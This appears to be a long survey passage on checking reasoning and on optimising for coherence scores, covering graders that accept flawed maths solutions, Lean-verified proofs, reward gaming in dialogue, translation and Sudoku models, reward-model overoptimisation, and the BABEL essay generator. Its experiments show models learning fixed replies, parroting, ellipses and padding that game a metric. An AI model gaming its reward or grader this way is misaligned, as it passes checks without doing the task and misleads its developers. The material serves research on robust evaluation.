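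MarODE can't detect a conclusion that doesn't follow from the steps. If someone changed "so the claim is false" to "so the claim is true" in the verdict, the score would stay the same. A trace that moves smoothly from a mistaken assumption to a wrong answer can also score well, unless the supplied evidence contradicts one of its steps.

Rewarding a steady direction may even penalize good reasoning. A proof by contradiction assumes a claim and then shows that it leads to an impossibility, so its steps are meant to conflict. A model that corrects its own mistake may also contradict its previous step. Directional consistency scores would tend to be lower in both cases, though these conflicts are often signs of care.

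### Flawed solutions with the right answer

Measuring how often a checker accepts bad reasoning requires traces that are known to be flawed. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a collection of 1,001 maths solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, called VAIR (Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning). They started from correct solutions to school and competition problems and introduced one of four flaws:

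- Missing premises: the problem no longer states a fact that the solution uses.
- Shuffled reasoning: the steps are in random order.
- Missing reasoning: an essential step is absent.
- Circular reasoning: the solution asserts the answer in confident academic language instead of deriving it.

Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with 3 reserved for flawless work. The models also solved the original problems, graded correct solutions and graded solutions that were wrong in both reasoning and answer. They did very well on all three of these tasks. Every model solved at least 94.7% of the problems, gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the correct solutions and marked down at least 97.4% of those with wrong answers. The results on VAIR were much worse:

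| Grader | Share of flawed solutions given full marks |
|---|---|
| GPT o1 | 74.8% |
| GPT-5 | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.6% |
| Human volunteers, on easier problems | 25.5% |

Sun and colleagues call the difference between solving problems and grading solutions a production–evaluation gap. They found only a small gap in 195 volunteers, who solved 80.8% of problems and correctly graded 74.5% of VAIR solutions. They also report that people spot these flaws better than most of the models do.

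That comparison somewhat favors the volunteers. They saw only the easier GSM8K problems, while the models also graded harder ones. The volunteers withheld full marks from 17% of the correct solutions, while no model did so for more than 9.5%, and a strict grader will catch more flaws partly by accident. Claude Fable 5 did better than the volunteers on both correct and flawed solutions.

### Whether every VAIR flaw is really a flaw

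The models detected most of the circular solutions, but many had trouble with shuffled steps and all of them did badly on missing reasoning. In one example, Henry takes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution gives 40 miles as the distance left after the first stop and 25 miles as the distance between the stops, but omits the subtraction 40 − 15. DeepSeek R1 detected the omission but excused it by assuming that the student had done the subtraction mentally.

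Many human teachers would do the same, and the volunteers were close to chance at detecting missing reasoning. The instructions listed "logical leaps" among the errors, but none of the six worked examples lost marks for a missing step. One of them skipped its last subtraction but lost marks only for inventing facts. Some of the measured failures may therefore be disagreements about how much work a solution has to show.

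Even the circular solutions leave some room for argument. One is for a problem about how many trucks Jeff owns if he has twice as many cars as trucks and 60 vehicles in total. The solution appeals to an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", but it also states that 20 is the number that makes 60 when added to its double. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited the student with an equation that the student never wrote. But the equation restates a fact in the solution, and checking that fact is enough to show that 20 is right.

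Missing premises are harder to excuse. If the problem doesn't say how many students are in the class and a solution uses the number 24, that number is made up, even if the final answer is correct.

### How the right answer misleads the grader

Sun and colleagues think that the graders have an answer confirmation bias. A model that can easily solve a problem may work out the answer, find that it matches the solution's answer and judge the steps too leniently. Many of the graders' reasoning traces fit this description. GPT-5.4 recalculated every number in one shuffled solution, found that they all matched and described the scrambled order as only "not ideal".

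To test the idea, the researchers took flawed solutions that four open models had wrongly accepted and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models then rejected 50% to 87% of them. When the researchers left the text alone and replaced only the models' internal representation of the answer with that of the wrong answer, the models rejected 52% to 86%.

This shows that the stated answer strongly affects the verdict. It is weaker evidence that the models check the answer instead of the steps, because a grader that follows each step can also notice when a solution calculates 20 in its last line and then gives 21 as its answer.

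Linear probes, the simple classifiers that did well on the story about Mary the vegetarian, did worse here. In GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a probe separated valid from invalid reasoning with about 89% accuracy when the model's own verdict was right. On flawed solutions that had fooled the model, accuracy fell below 50%. The probe was trained only on cases where the verdict was right, so it may have learned to predict the verdict rather than validity. But a probe trained on all the cases still did little better than chance on the solutions that had fooled the model.

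Developers also train models, called process reward models, specifically to score each step of a solution. Sun and colleagues counted a solution as wrong if any step scored below 0.5, so that a high average couldn't hide one bad step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B still correctly graded only 67.8% of the VAIR solutions, compared with 93.8% of the solutions with wrong answers. On missing reasoning, it was right 49% of the time. A missing step has no score, so the model can detect the gap only by comparing the next step with everything before it.

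The way developers label the training data may contribute. They often have a language model finish a partial solution many times, then score the latest step by how often the final answer is right. A strong model can often recover from a bad step, so the bad step gets a good label.

### The case for using these checks anyway

The checks are still useful. The best graders now catch most of the VAIR flaws, and they have improved quickly, from 25% caught by GPT o1 to 83% by Claude Fable 5. They also reliably notice flawed reasoning that leads to a wrong answer on a problem they can solve. To test whether the graders were just recognizing the style of the machine-written wrong solutions, Sun and colleagues made the wrong solutions imitate the style of the originals. Five recent models still caught between 89% and 99.6% of them.

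An imperfect grader can still remove most flawed solutions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 solutions with right answers have flawed reasoning, and the grader rejects 5% of the other 900 by mistake. If it misses 16.6% of the flawed solutions, it accepts 855 good ones and about 17 flawed ones, so the flawed share falls from 10% of all solutions to about 2% of those accepted. With GPT-5's miss rate, the flawed share would fall to about 5%.

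Coherence metrics could also complement a grader that relies too heavily on the answer. Many of these powerful models missed shuffled steps, the kind of damage the older metrics were designed to detect. GPT-2 Medium could usually tell a shuffled news article from the original, though it had both versions to compare. None of these studies combined the two kinds of check, so it isn't clear how much that would help.

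Flawed reasoning is harder to detect when nobody knows the answer to the question. On GSM8K, a grader can solve the problem and compare answers. It can't do that reliably on problems beyond its ability, which is when a user most needs the reasoning trace. The high detection rates for wrong answers may depend on the grader's ability to find the right answer, so they may not carry over to such problems. VAIR also contains worked solutions rather than long mathematical proofs, which may have no final number to compare.

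### Checking a formal proof

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated premises by fixed rules, so no grader has to judge the proof. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the proof assistant Lean 4 to train and check language models on logic problems, where the model must decide whether a claim is true, false or unknown given some premises.

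For each problem, VeriLogic translates the premises and the claim from English into Lean. The model then writes separate arguments for the claim, against it, and for the view that the premises don't settle it. The first two can include a formal proof. If Lean rejects a proof, the model gets the error message and can try again up to three times.

In one problem, Elian appreciates culture. Anyone who appreciates culture travels extensively, and anyone who travels extensively becomes experienced. If Elian is experienced, he can't both lack refinement and be sophisticated. He is sophisticated. He either lacks refinement or has good taste, and he can't have both good and bad taste. The question is whether he has bad taste.

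The proof shows that Elian is experienced, so he doesn't lack refinement, so he has good taste and therefore not bad taste. If the model had left out the refinement step, the last step would have had no support and Lean would have rejected the proof. The graders in VAIR missed this kind of omission most often.

Lean accepted only 58.0% of the translations at first, but 99.6% after repairs. For the proofs, acceptance rose from 42.3% to 76.4%. Chen and colleagues also kept only problems that could pass the translation check and, for true and false claims, only those with a proof that Lean accepted, so pass rates on arbitrary text would probably be lower.

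VeriLogic also uses Lean's verdicts as training rewards, which it assigns separately to each line of reasoning. A model that argues for a true claim but submits a faulty proof earns credit for the right judgement but none for the proof or for consistency. The complete system raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on six sets of logic problems from 90.0% to 96.5%, compared with 94.7% for the best competing method.

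However, accuracy is weak evidence that the reasoning improved. Providing the problems in formal notation had already raised accuracy from 80.7% to 90.0% without any training. Ordinary training on right answers then raised it to 92.7%, and training with random rewards reached 91.9%. When no proof succeeds, VeriLogic uses the model's unproved answer, so a final answer can be correct without Lean having verified it.

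### What the proof doesn't cover

Lean's guarantee applies to the formal proof, and Chen and colleagues are clear about several things that it doesn't extend to.

The translation from English matters most, because Lean can't check whether the formal premises mean the same as the English ones. "Only cracked bridges are unsafe" means that every unsafe bridge is cracked. A careless translator could write instead that every cracked bridge is unsafe, and Lean would then accept the bridge argument even though the English version is invalid.

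Lean also can't certify the answer "unknown". To show that the premises don't settle whether a statement is true, one would have to rule out every possible proof of the statement or its negation, and failing to find one isn't enough. VeriLogic therefore gives no proof reward for this answer.

Nothing checks the reasoning in the English explanation either. A model could write an invalid argument in English next to a correct formal proof, and Lean would still accept the proof. VeriLogic checks whether the model's stated verdict agrees with the proof and the final answer, but not whether each sentence follows from the one before.

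Finally, the proof does not show that the premises are true. Lean would accept a proof that the Moon melts in sunlight from the premises that the Moon is made of cheese and that cheese melts in sunlight. If the premises contradict each other, Lean would accept a proof of any statement.

Other systems try to check the steps one at a time. *VeryTrace* (2026) rewrites a trace in a structured language and labels each step as a computation, an assumption, a deduction or a conclusion. A program can check a computation by redoing it. Deductions have to follow a pattern from a fixed library, which makes them easier to audit. An assumption is harder to verify because it isn't meant to follow from earlier steps.

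*LogicTrack* (2026) checks each step as the model writes it. The model states which earlier facts it is using, explains the step and gives a conclusion. A logic solver then tests whether the conclusion follows from those facts, and later steps can build on it only if it does. This would catch a missing step that later steps depend on. The solver doesn't assess the explanation, but a separate judge decides whether it has a proper basis in the context.

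## Experiments that optimise a system for a coherence score

VeriLogic can reward a model for passing Lean's check because any proof that passes is valid. But some bad texts get high coherence scores, and training can push a model towards them even if no human writer would have produced them.

### How a score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts a model according to the scores of the model's own output. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on a metric that scores replies from 0 to 1. One update might go as follows:

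1. The program picks a conversation that ends "My cat got out last night."
2. The chatbot generates a reply token by token, drawing each from its probabilities. This time it produces "I'm sorry to hear that. What happened?"
3. The metric gives the reply 0.9.
4. The program subtracts the score it expected for this conversation, say 0.6. The difference, 0.3, is the advantage.
5. The program changes the chatbot's parameters slightly, so that this reply becomes more probable in this conversation. A negative advantage would make it less probable.

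As a formula,

> change in parameters = step size × advantage × gradient of log P(reply | conversation)

where the gradient is the direction that raises the reply's log-probability fastest.

The update depends on the score of 0.9, not on why the reply received it. Because the chatbot uses the same parameters in every conversation, the update also makes the reply a little more probable in other conversations. If the reply scores 0.9 there too, thousands of updates can lead the chatbot to give it in response to every message.

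### Early coherence rewards

Early results were encouraging. Wu and Hu (2018), in *Learning to Extract Coherent Summary via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network on unlabelled text to recognise coherence across sentences. They then rewarded a summarizer for a combination of that network's score and ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human summary. In their qualitative evaluation, the summaries were more coherent and readable. Also in 2018, Bosselut and colleagues rewarded a recipe generator for plausible sentence order and reported more coherent and less repetitive text.

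Wu and Hu's system couldn't produce gibberish because it built summaries by selecting sentences from the article, and ROUGE favoured sentences with relevant content. A chatbot that can write anything has far more ways to raise its score than this system did.

### Replies that dialogue metrics overrate

In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) looked for such failures by training Blenderbot, a leading dialogue model at the time, separately on each of six metrics that rate a reply given the conversation so far. They used three conversation datasets and ran each experiment ten times, with 7,500 updates per run, keeping the highest-scoring run.

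The chatbot almost always settled on one of three strategies:

- Fixed response: it gives the same reply whatever the conversation. After training on a metric called MAUDE, its reply was "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" When this followed a remark about a meeting with a superior, MAUDE scored it 0.99.
- Parrot: it copies parts of the conversation, sometimes changing "you" to "I".
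- Pattern: it puts copied words into a template that starts "I'm not sure if I'd like to" and ends "I'll let you know if I do."

The table shows the results on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The last column gives the score for copying the conversation, which Deriu and colleagues tested separately.

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Score of human replies | Score after training | Score of copying |
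|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR Ret | 0.56 | 0.928 | 0.998 (parrot) | 0.998 |
| USR MLM | 0.14 | 0.409 | 0.505 (fixed) | 0.811 |
| USR Full, which combines the two above | 0.56 | 7.904 | 7.091 (pattern) | 9.429 |
| ATT | 0.15 | 0.0006 | 0.435 (fixed) | 0.0002 |
| MAUDE | 0.21 | 0.898 | 0.985 (fixed) | 0.921 |
| BlenderLM | 0.20 | 0.183 | 0.239 (fixed) | 0.233 |

The fixed response for ATT was a jumble of exclamation marks, asterisks and repeated words, and it scored about 700 times as high as human replies. The other fixed responses were mostly polite and grammatical, so someone who read only one of them might not notice a problem.

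High correlation with human ratings did little to protect a metric from being gamed. USR Ret had one of the two highest correlations in the table, yet it gave a nearly perfect score to a system that just parroted its input.

Plain copying scored 9.429 on USR Full, well above human replies, while the trained chatbot scored below them. The training failed to find this serious weakness, so a metric may appear to resist gaming in one such experiment only because the search was poor.

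### Metrics that are right almost all the time

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) showed that a metric can be highly accurate on ordinary examples and still produce a bad model when used as a training reward. The paper's clearest demonstration uses Sudoku, because a program can check whether a completed grid is valid. A model receives the first part of a grid as a string of digits and writes the rest. Its reward is the probability that the grid is valid, as estimated by a classifier trained on a million labelled grids.

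The researchers mislabelled 500 invalid grids as valid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid in the training data did. The classifier was still 99.3% accurate on test grids. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the model's grids ended in 7. The average reward was above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. A model trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the 500 mislabelled ones, succeeded 74.7% of the time.

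Similar failures occurred in real text without any planted errors. One experiment based the reward for a Chinese–English translation model on experts' markings of translation errors. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as free of error, which is reasonable, since an ellipsis is seldom the mistake in a sentence. After training, more than three quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis. In another run, the model favoured the word "conduct", and one translation said that countries that had reported Zika cases "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus".

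Other failures came from gaps in the metric's training data. One summarizer was rewarded for summaries that a classifier judged faithful to a set of articles. The classifier had been trained on no summary shorter than seven tokens. The summarizer learned to write summaries too short to say much that could be false, with more than 90% at two tokens or fewer.

Gaming is harder to spot with BLEURT, a metric trained on expert ratings of translations. Training a German–English model on it raised the average test score from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of long passages became more repetitive. BLEURT gave an average of 42.7 to translations in which over 40% of three-token sequences were repeats, and 42.3 to those with under 20%. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in BLEURT's training data were above the 40% level.

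Pang and colleagues set out to show that these failures can happen under reasonable settings, not to measure how often they do. Their models were also small and specialised.

### How quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the general effect of optimising for a proxy score. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, called "gold" scores. They trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised answers for the score of one of these proxy models and recorded how the gold score changed.

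They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, in which a model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The distance from the original model is

> d = √KL(optimised model | original model)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the analysis of perplexity. If optimisation has changed nothing, d is 0. The average gold score, starting from 0, closely followed these curves:

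> best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − βd)
>
> reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β log d)

The constant α governs the early gains and β the later losses. Both depend on the proxy.

For best-of-n, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 1,000, that is 6.91 − 0.999 = 5.91, so d is about 2.43. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 (invented values), the gold score is 2.43 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.43), or about 0.95. Repeating the calculation for other values of n gives:

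| Answers sampled (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, which is 2 here, and then falls. The proxy score keeps rising, so someone who follows only the proxy sees steady progress. The OpenAI researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. The formula is therefore more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

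One question from their experiments was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? These were some of the winning answers under a proxy with 12 million parameters:

| Answers sampled | Winning answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
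| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The search finds the right answer early, then replaces it with worse answers that the proxy scores higher. The gold score fluctuates because this is a single question, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many questions. The gold model also scores the pothole answer above the sponge answer, so it is an imperfect substitute for human judgment.

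Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than guessing.

It isn't clear whether stronger generators game their rewards more. The OpenAI experiments compared only two generator sizes. The one with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Pang and colleagues cite a 2022 study of tasks such as traffic control, in which more capable systems exploited flawed rewards better and did worse on the real goal.

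*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human ones.

GPT-4 was the independent measure there. A developer who trains a model on an LLM judge's ratings or rubric marks uses the judge as the proxy instead. None of these experiments did that, so they don't show how far a current judge's ratings can rise before the writing gets worse. A strong judge may allow more optimisation, as the larger reward models did. But the graders tested on VAIR often gave full marks to solutions with missing steps, and a reward based on such marks would do little to discourage omissions. Finding where quality starts to fall would require blind human ratings or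 another measure not used in training.

### More sampling steps and lower perplexity

Gaming can also happen without a reward. In Franca and Tong's data, text from two diffusion models, CoBit-M and ELF-B, improved in perplexity as the models took more sampling steps, but its energy distance from human text grew. Energy distance compares collections of texts by features such as the entities they mention.

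CoBit-M's texts became more similar to one another. Their self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the texts in a collection share, reached 0.545, compared with 0.050 for real text and at most 0.137 for any other trained generator in the main OpenWebText comparison. Individual ELF-B texts instead became more repetitive.

At 256 steps, CoBit-M had a perplexity of 19.3, the best of the 12 trained generators. It also had an average rank of 12.00 across six distributional metrics, the worst of the 12. Plaid, whose perplexity was only slightly worse, had an average rank of 4.00.

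The scoring model, GPT-2 Large, is not used to generate these texts, and taking more steps is an ordinary way to try to improve a diffusion model. But a developer who tries several step counts and publishes the one with the lowest perplexity is optimising for perplexity, even without intending to game it, and here that choice would favour a less human-like collection of texts.

The problem is mainly with the texts as a collection, and the individual texts needn't be bad. Nemotron, the LLM judge that agreed best with human readers, ranked CoBit-M third among the trained generators.

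### Penalties for drifting from the starting model

The most common remedy is to subtract a penalty when the trained model moves away from the original:

> adjusted reward = score − β × log[P(text under the trained model) / P(text under the original model)]

This β is a penalty weight that the developer chooses, not the constant in the curves above. If β is 0.1 and a text has become 148 times as probable, the penalty is 0.1 × log 148, or about 0.5.

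The evidence for these penalties is weak. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the penalty worked like stopping training early. At a given distance from the original model, penalised runs had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. Pang and colleagues used a penalty in all their translation runs, but the ellipses still appeared, and the repetition persisted even with a large β.

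Stopping early is still valuable if the developer knows when to stop. In the best-of-n example, sampling 147 answers is better than sampling 60,000, but the developer can only tell this from the gold scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) therefore examines how the limit on drift should depend on the number of human comparisons used to build the proxy.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model also discourages the system from correcting that model's faults. Pang and colleagues note that ordinary language models can give high probability to repetitive or unreasonably short text.

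A developer can instead penalise a specific shortcut, such as length. In the 2024 study of direct methods, a length correction did not fix overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Pang and colleagues expect banning particular words to have a similar result, because the model could find other features that are harder to recognise.

### Several metrics, and one held out of training

A reward can combine several metrics, in the hope that a bad text won't score well on all of them. The results for USR Full give this idea limited support, since training on it never produced a strategy that clearly beat human replies. The closest was a parrot that scored 7.54 on PersonaChat, another of the three collections, where human replies scored 7.51. But copying beat human replies on USR Full in all three collections, so combining the metrics did not remove the weakness.

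Another approach is to leave one metric out of the reward and use it only as a check. This worked in the ellipsis experiment, which left out BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The model's BLEU score was 23.1 before reinforcement learning and never above 21.0 afterwards, even though its reward rose.

The held-out metric must have different weaknesses from the metric used as the reward. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on USR Ret, ends up with one that copies its input, and checks it with the other five metrics. On DailyDialog, four of them would also score copying above human replies. ATT would not, but training on ATT produces the jumble of exclamation marks. BLEU was useful because it compares the output with a human translation, which the reward did not do.

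A held-out metric also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the developer trains 50 versions and keeps the one that scores highest on it, the developer is optimising for that metric too, though less strongly than for the reward.

### Diversity checks and fresh ratings

Collapse onto one reply is easy to detect in a collection of replies. Deriu and colleagues wrote simple rules based on how often the chatbot repeated a reply, how varied its vocabulary was and how much it copied from the conversation. The rules identified the chatbot's strategy in 72% of cases. Most failures involved chatbots that varied a fixed response. For example, the chatbot trained on ATT with PersonaChat gave its most common reply only 14% of the time because it kept rearranging the same few tokens.

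No single check covers every form of repetition. Self-BLEU detects CoBit-M's repetition, while ELF-B's shows up as falling entropy within each text. Even a perfect set of diversity checks would not measure coherence, since a generator can contradict itself in a different way in every text.

Human raters can catch failures that nobody anticipated, provided they keep rating the model's latest output. The developer then retrains the metric on those ratings, so a reply that scores well but reads badly gets a lower score in the next round. The OpenAI researchers estimated the benefit from their own curve. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each, the final gold score rises by

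> β × d × log k

This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances can be added together. They did not test it. Pang and colleagues describe the approach as successful so far but expensive, especially when the raters must be translators.

### Scoring against a reference answer

A grader with a correct answer to compare against relies less on how convincing a text sounds. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues tested whether such graders are hard to fool in *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026). Two language models answered about 3,600 questions from two difficult benchmarks, and four models compared their answers with the correct ones. The answering models also tried three tactics: padding the answer, hedging with several answers when unsure, and giving the right answer first and a contradictory one later.

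Under simple right-or-wrong grading, plain answers nearly always scored higher on average than manipulated ones. The exception was Gemma-2-2B, the smallest grader, which gave inflated scores on one benchmark, GPQA Diamond.

Hedging on that benchmark turned a wrong mark into a right one in 0% to 9% of cases, depending on the models and the type of question. When answers were graded on a scale from 0 to 1, it raised the score in 13% to 49% of cases. Khatore and colleagues conclude that right-or-wrong grading is more robust. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because any increase on the scale counts as a success, even one of 0.1. Still, hedging slightly raised the average score of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, in seven of eight comparisons on that scale. It lowered the other model's average in all eight.

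The study used fixed prompts and did not train a model against the grader, so it provides little evidence about how the grader would perform as a reward. The hedging prompt also included a statement that the model need not be accurate, so some of the lower scores may just reflect worse answers.

Most writing has no single correct text to compare it with. A reasoning trace may have a reference answer, but comparing the two tests only the conclusion, and the VAIR solutions all had correct conclusions.

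## Reports from essay marking and model research

Students were writing to score well with marking programs long before anyone trained a chatbot on such scores, so essay marking offers a long record of how people respond to automatic scoring. Newer reports come from language model studies that use a coherence score to decide which outputs count as data.

### What an essay scorer measures

Ellis Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, distinguished two kinds of variable. A "trin" is an intrinsic quality that a marker cares about, such as good word choice. A "prox" is something a computer can count that roughly tracks a trin, such as the share of words missing from a list of common ones. Les Perelman, a prominent critic of machine marking who directed writing programmes at MIT, argues in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) that commercial scorers have hardly moved beyond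 measuring proxes. He compares a prox to a wall of bookshelves, which suggests that the owner is well read, although anyone can buy books by the foot.

Much of the dispute concerns e-rater, a scorer from Educational Testing Service (ETS). ETS runs the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, list the features that the program measures:

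| Area | Features |
|---|---|
| Errors | Grammar, usage, mechanics |
| Wording | Rarity of vocabulary, word length, correct prepositions and word combinations |
| Structure | Organisation, development, variety of sentences |
| New in the 2016 version | Overall grammaticality, discourse coherence, use of source material |

The program combines them by linear regression:

> essay score = w₀ + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

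Each f is a feature and each w is a weight. ETS sets the weights so that the total comes close to human marks. The terms are added together, so rare words get the same credit whether or not they fit the sentence. The discourse coherence feature relies on transition words and chains of related words, so it measures cohesion in Halliday and Hasan's sense.

Under the GRE procedure that Perelman quotes from ETS, a trained person marks each essay first, and then e-rater scores it. If the two scores are close, the final score is their average. Otherwise a second person marks the essay, and the final score is based on the two human marks.

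### The BABEL generator

In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, built a program to show that these scorers give high scores to meaningless text. They met once a week and finished the program, the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator (BABEL), in four weeks. The user types one to three keywords, and BABEL produces an essay of about 500 words. It uses software that generates random sentences from a grammar, and it fills them with long, rare words and common transitions. One essay contains the sentence "The reprimand should, in any case, be rapacious, abhorrent, and enthusiastic."

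BABEL essays received high scores from all four scoring engines the team could access. Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper*, citing the Chronicle of Higher Education, reports a score of 5.4 out of 6 on MY Access!, a commercial writing tutor. Perelman submitted 38 essays to e-rater through a GRE practice website. All of them scored between 4 and 6 on a 1-to-6 scale, and 16 got the top mark.

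Fourteen of those 16 essays had between 950 and 999 words. Perelman made the longer essays by mixing paragraphs from two BABEL texts on the same keywords, because he knew that e-rater rewards length. Without the lengths of the other 22 essays, it is hard to tell how much the padding contributed.

The practice site had no human marker. In a real GRE, the first human marker would have given the essay a very low mark, and the disagreement with e-rater would have brought in a second person. The BABEL results therefore show how e-rater behaves by itself, but they don't show that nonsense would have earned a good GRE score.

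### How ETS detects BABEL essays

Cahill and colleagues confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale. They generated more than 106,000 BABEL essays for 100 essay questions from five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and raised none of its built-in warnings. The 2016 version, with the coherence feature and other additions, gave many of the essays a 3 on three of the tasks. The scores hardly changed on a fourth task and didn't change on the fifth.

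The researchers then trained a classifier to tell BABEL essays from student essays with similar e-rater scores. It used only the features that e-rater already computes, and it classified all 41,260 test essays correctly. To check for false alarms, they ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests. It flagged 90 of them, according to the paper's breakdown by task. The 76 given in the paper's summary is the figure for one task. Human markers had given all but one of the flagged essays a 1 or judged them impossible to score.

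The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic shows why detection was so easy. It is the largest difference, across all possible cut-offs, between the share of BABEL essays and the share of student essays that fall below the cut-off. It is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution and 1 if some cut-off separates them completely.

| Feature | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, range over five tasks |
|---|---|
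| Rarity of vocabulary | 1.00 |
| Overall grammaticality | 0.97–1.00 |
| Word length | 0.97–0.99 |
| Discourse coherence | 0.22–0.88 |
| Mechanics | 0.21–0.37 |

A cut-off on vocabulary alone would have caught almost every BABEL essay. The coherence feature was much worse at separating BABEL essays from the others, although human readers notice incoherence first. So the detector identifies BABEL essays by their strange vocabulary, and a generator that wrote equally meaningless essays in ordinary words might avoid detection.

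In ordinary essays, rarer words tend to accompany better writing, so the regression gives credit for them. BABEL uses far rarer words than any student does, and the regression keeps adding credit at the same rate, so its essays can score so well despite looking unlike student work. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this the extremal kind of Goodhart's law.

Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general measure that looks for meaning. It represents each word by a vector, computes the cosine for every pair of content words in the essay, and takes the average:

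| Task | Average for BABEL essays | Average for student essays | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for a position (graduate test) | 0.096 | 0.126 | 0.90 |
| Evaluate an argument (graduate test) | 0.092 | 0.114 | 0.94 |
| Support a position (teachers' test) | 0.095 | 0.135 | 0.98 |
| Give an opinion (English test) | 0.093 | 0.132 | 0.98 |
| Compare two sources (English test) | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.60 |

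The measure works well on four tasks. On the last one, a statistic of 0.60 means the best cut-off might, for example, catch 80% of BABEL essays and wrongly flag 20% of the students' essays. The average also ignores word order, so scrambling all the words in an essay doesn't change its value.

### Whether BABEL matters if no student can use it

Perelman replied that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, because nobody can run BABEL in an exam room. He had built it to show that e-rater ignores meaning. He worries more that coaching schools teach BABEL's individual tricks, such as padding and lists of rare words, to students who can pay. He expects a detector trained on BABEL essays to miss an ordinary essay that uses these tricks.

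ETS agrees with part of this. Cahill and colleagues describe BABEL as an extreme case and say that an essay with only some nonsense in it would be harder to detect, but they doubt that a little nonsense would raise the score as much. They cite a 2014 ETS study that replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same score. Perelman objects that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words, which is a fair complaint about a study meant to test coaching.

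In a 2001 ETS experiment, experts in writing and language technology tried to write essays that e-rater would mark wrongly. They found it easier to get a mark that was too high than one that was too low, and could get an inflated mark by repeating the same paragraphs. ETS has since added a warning for excessive repetition to e-rater.

Evidence from real candidates is less direct. In 2012, ETS researchers reported that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human markers did. They suggested that coaching schools might be responsible, because a memorised passage can be grammatical and well structured without answering the question. Perelman suggests another cause: e-rater misses many errors with articles ("a" and "the"). Both explanations could be true, and the difference in scores doesn't show how many candidates had memorised passages.

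Students also wrote to a formula when the markers were human. Perelman cites a 1983 account of placement tests at Brooklyn College, where a whole batch of essays used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order in every paragraph. The readers noticed the pattern at once, but it would have raised the essays' scores on a metric that counts connectives.

### Shuffled essays

BABEL targeted scorers with hand-built features. In *Neural Automated Essay Scoring and Coherence Modeling for Adversarially Crafted Input*, Farag, Yannakoudakis and Briscoe (2018) asked whether neural networks, which learn their own features, were harder to fool. They used a leading neural essay scorer of the time, which processes an essay word by word and then averages the results. Their data was a public collection of 12,976 essays by pupils in grades 7 to 10.

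Researchers took the highest-marked essays and shuffled each one's sentences in ten different ways. Every sentence stayed grammatical, but the essay no longer made sense as a whole. They then added a coherence model, which takes three sentences at a time and estimates whether they are in their original order.

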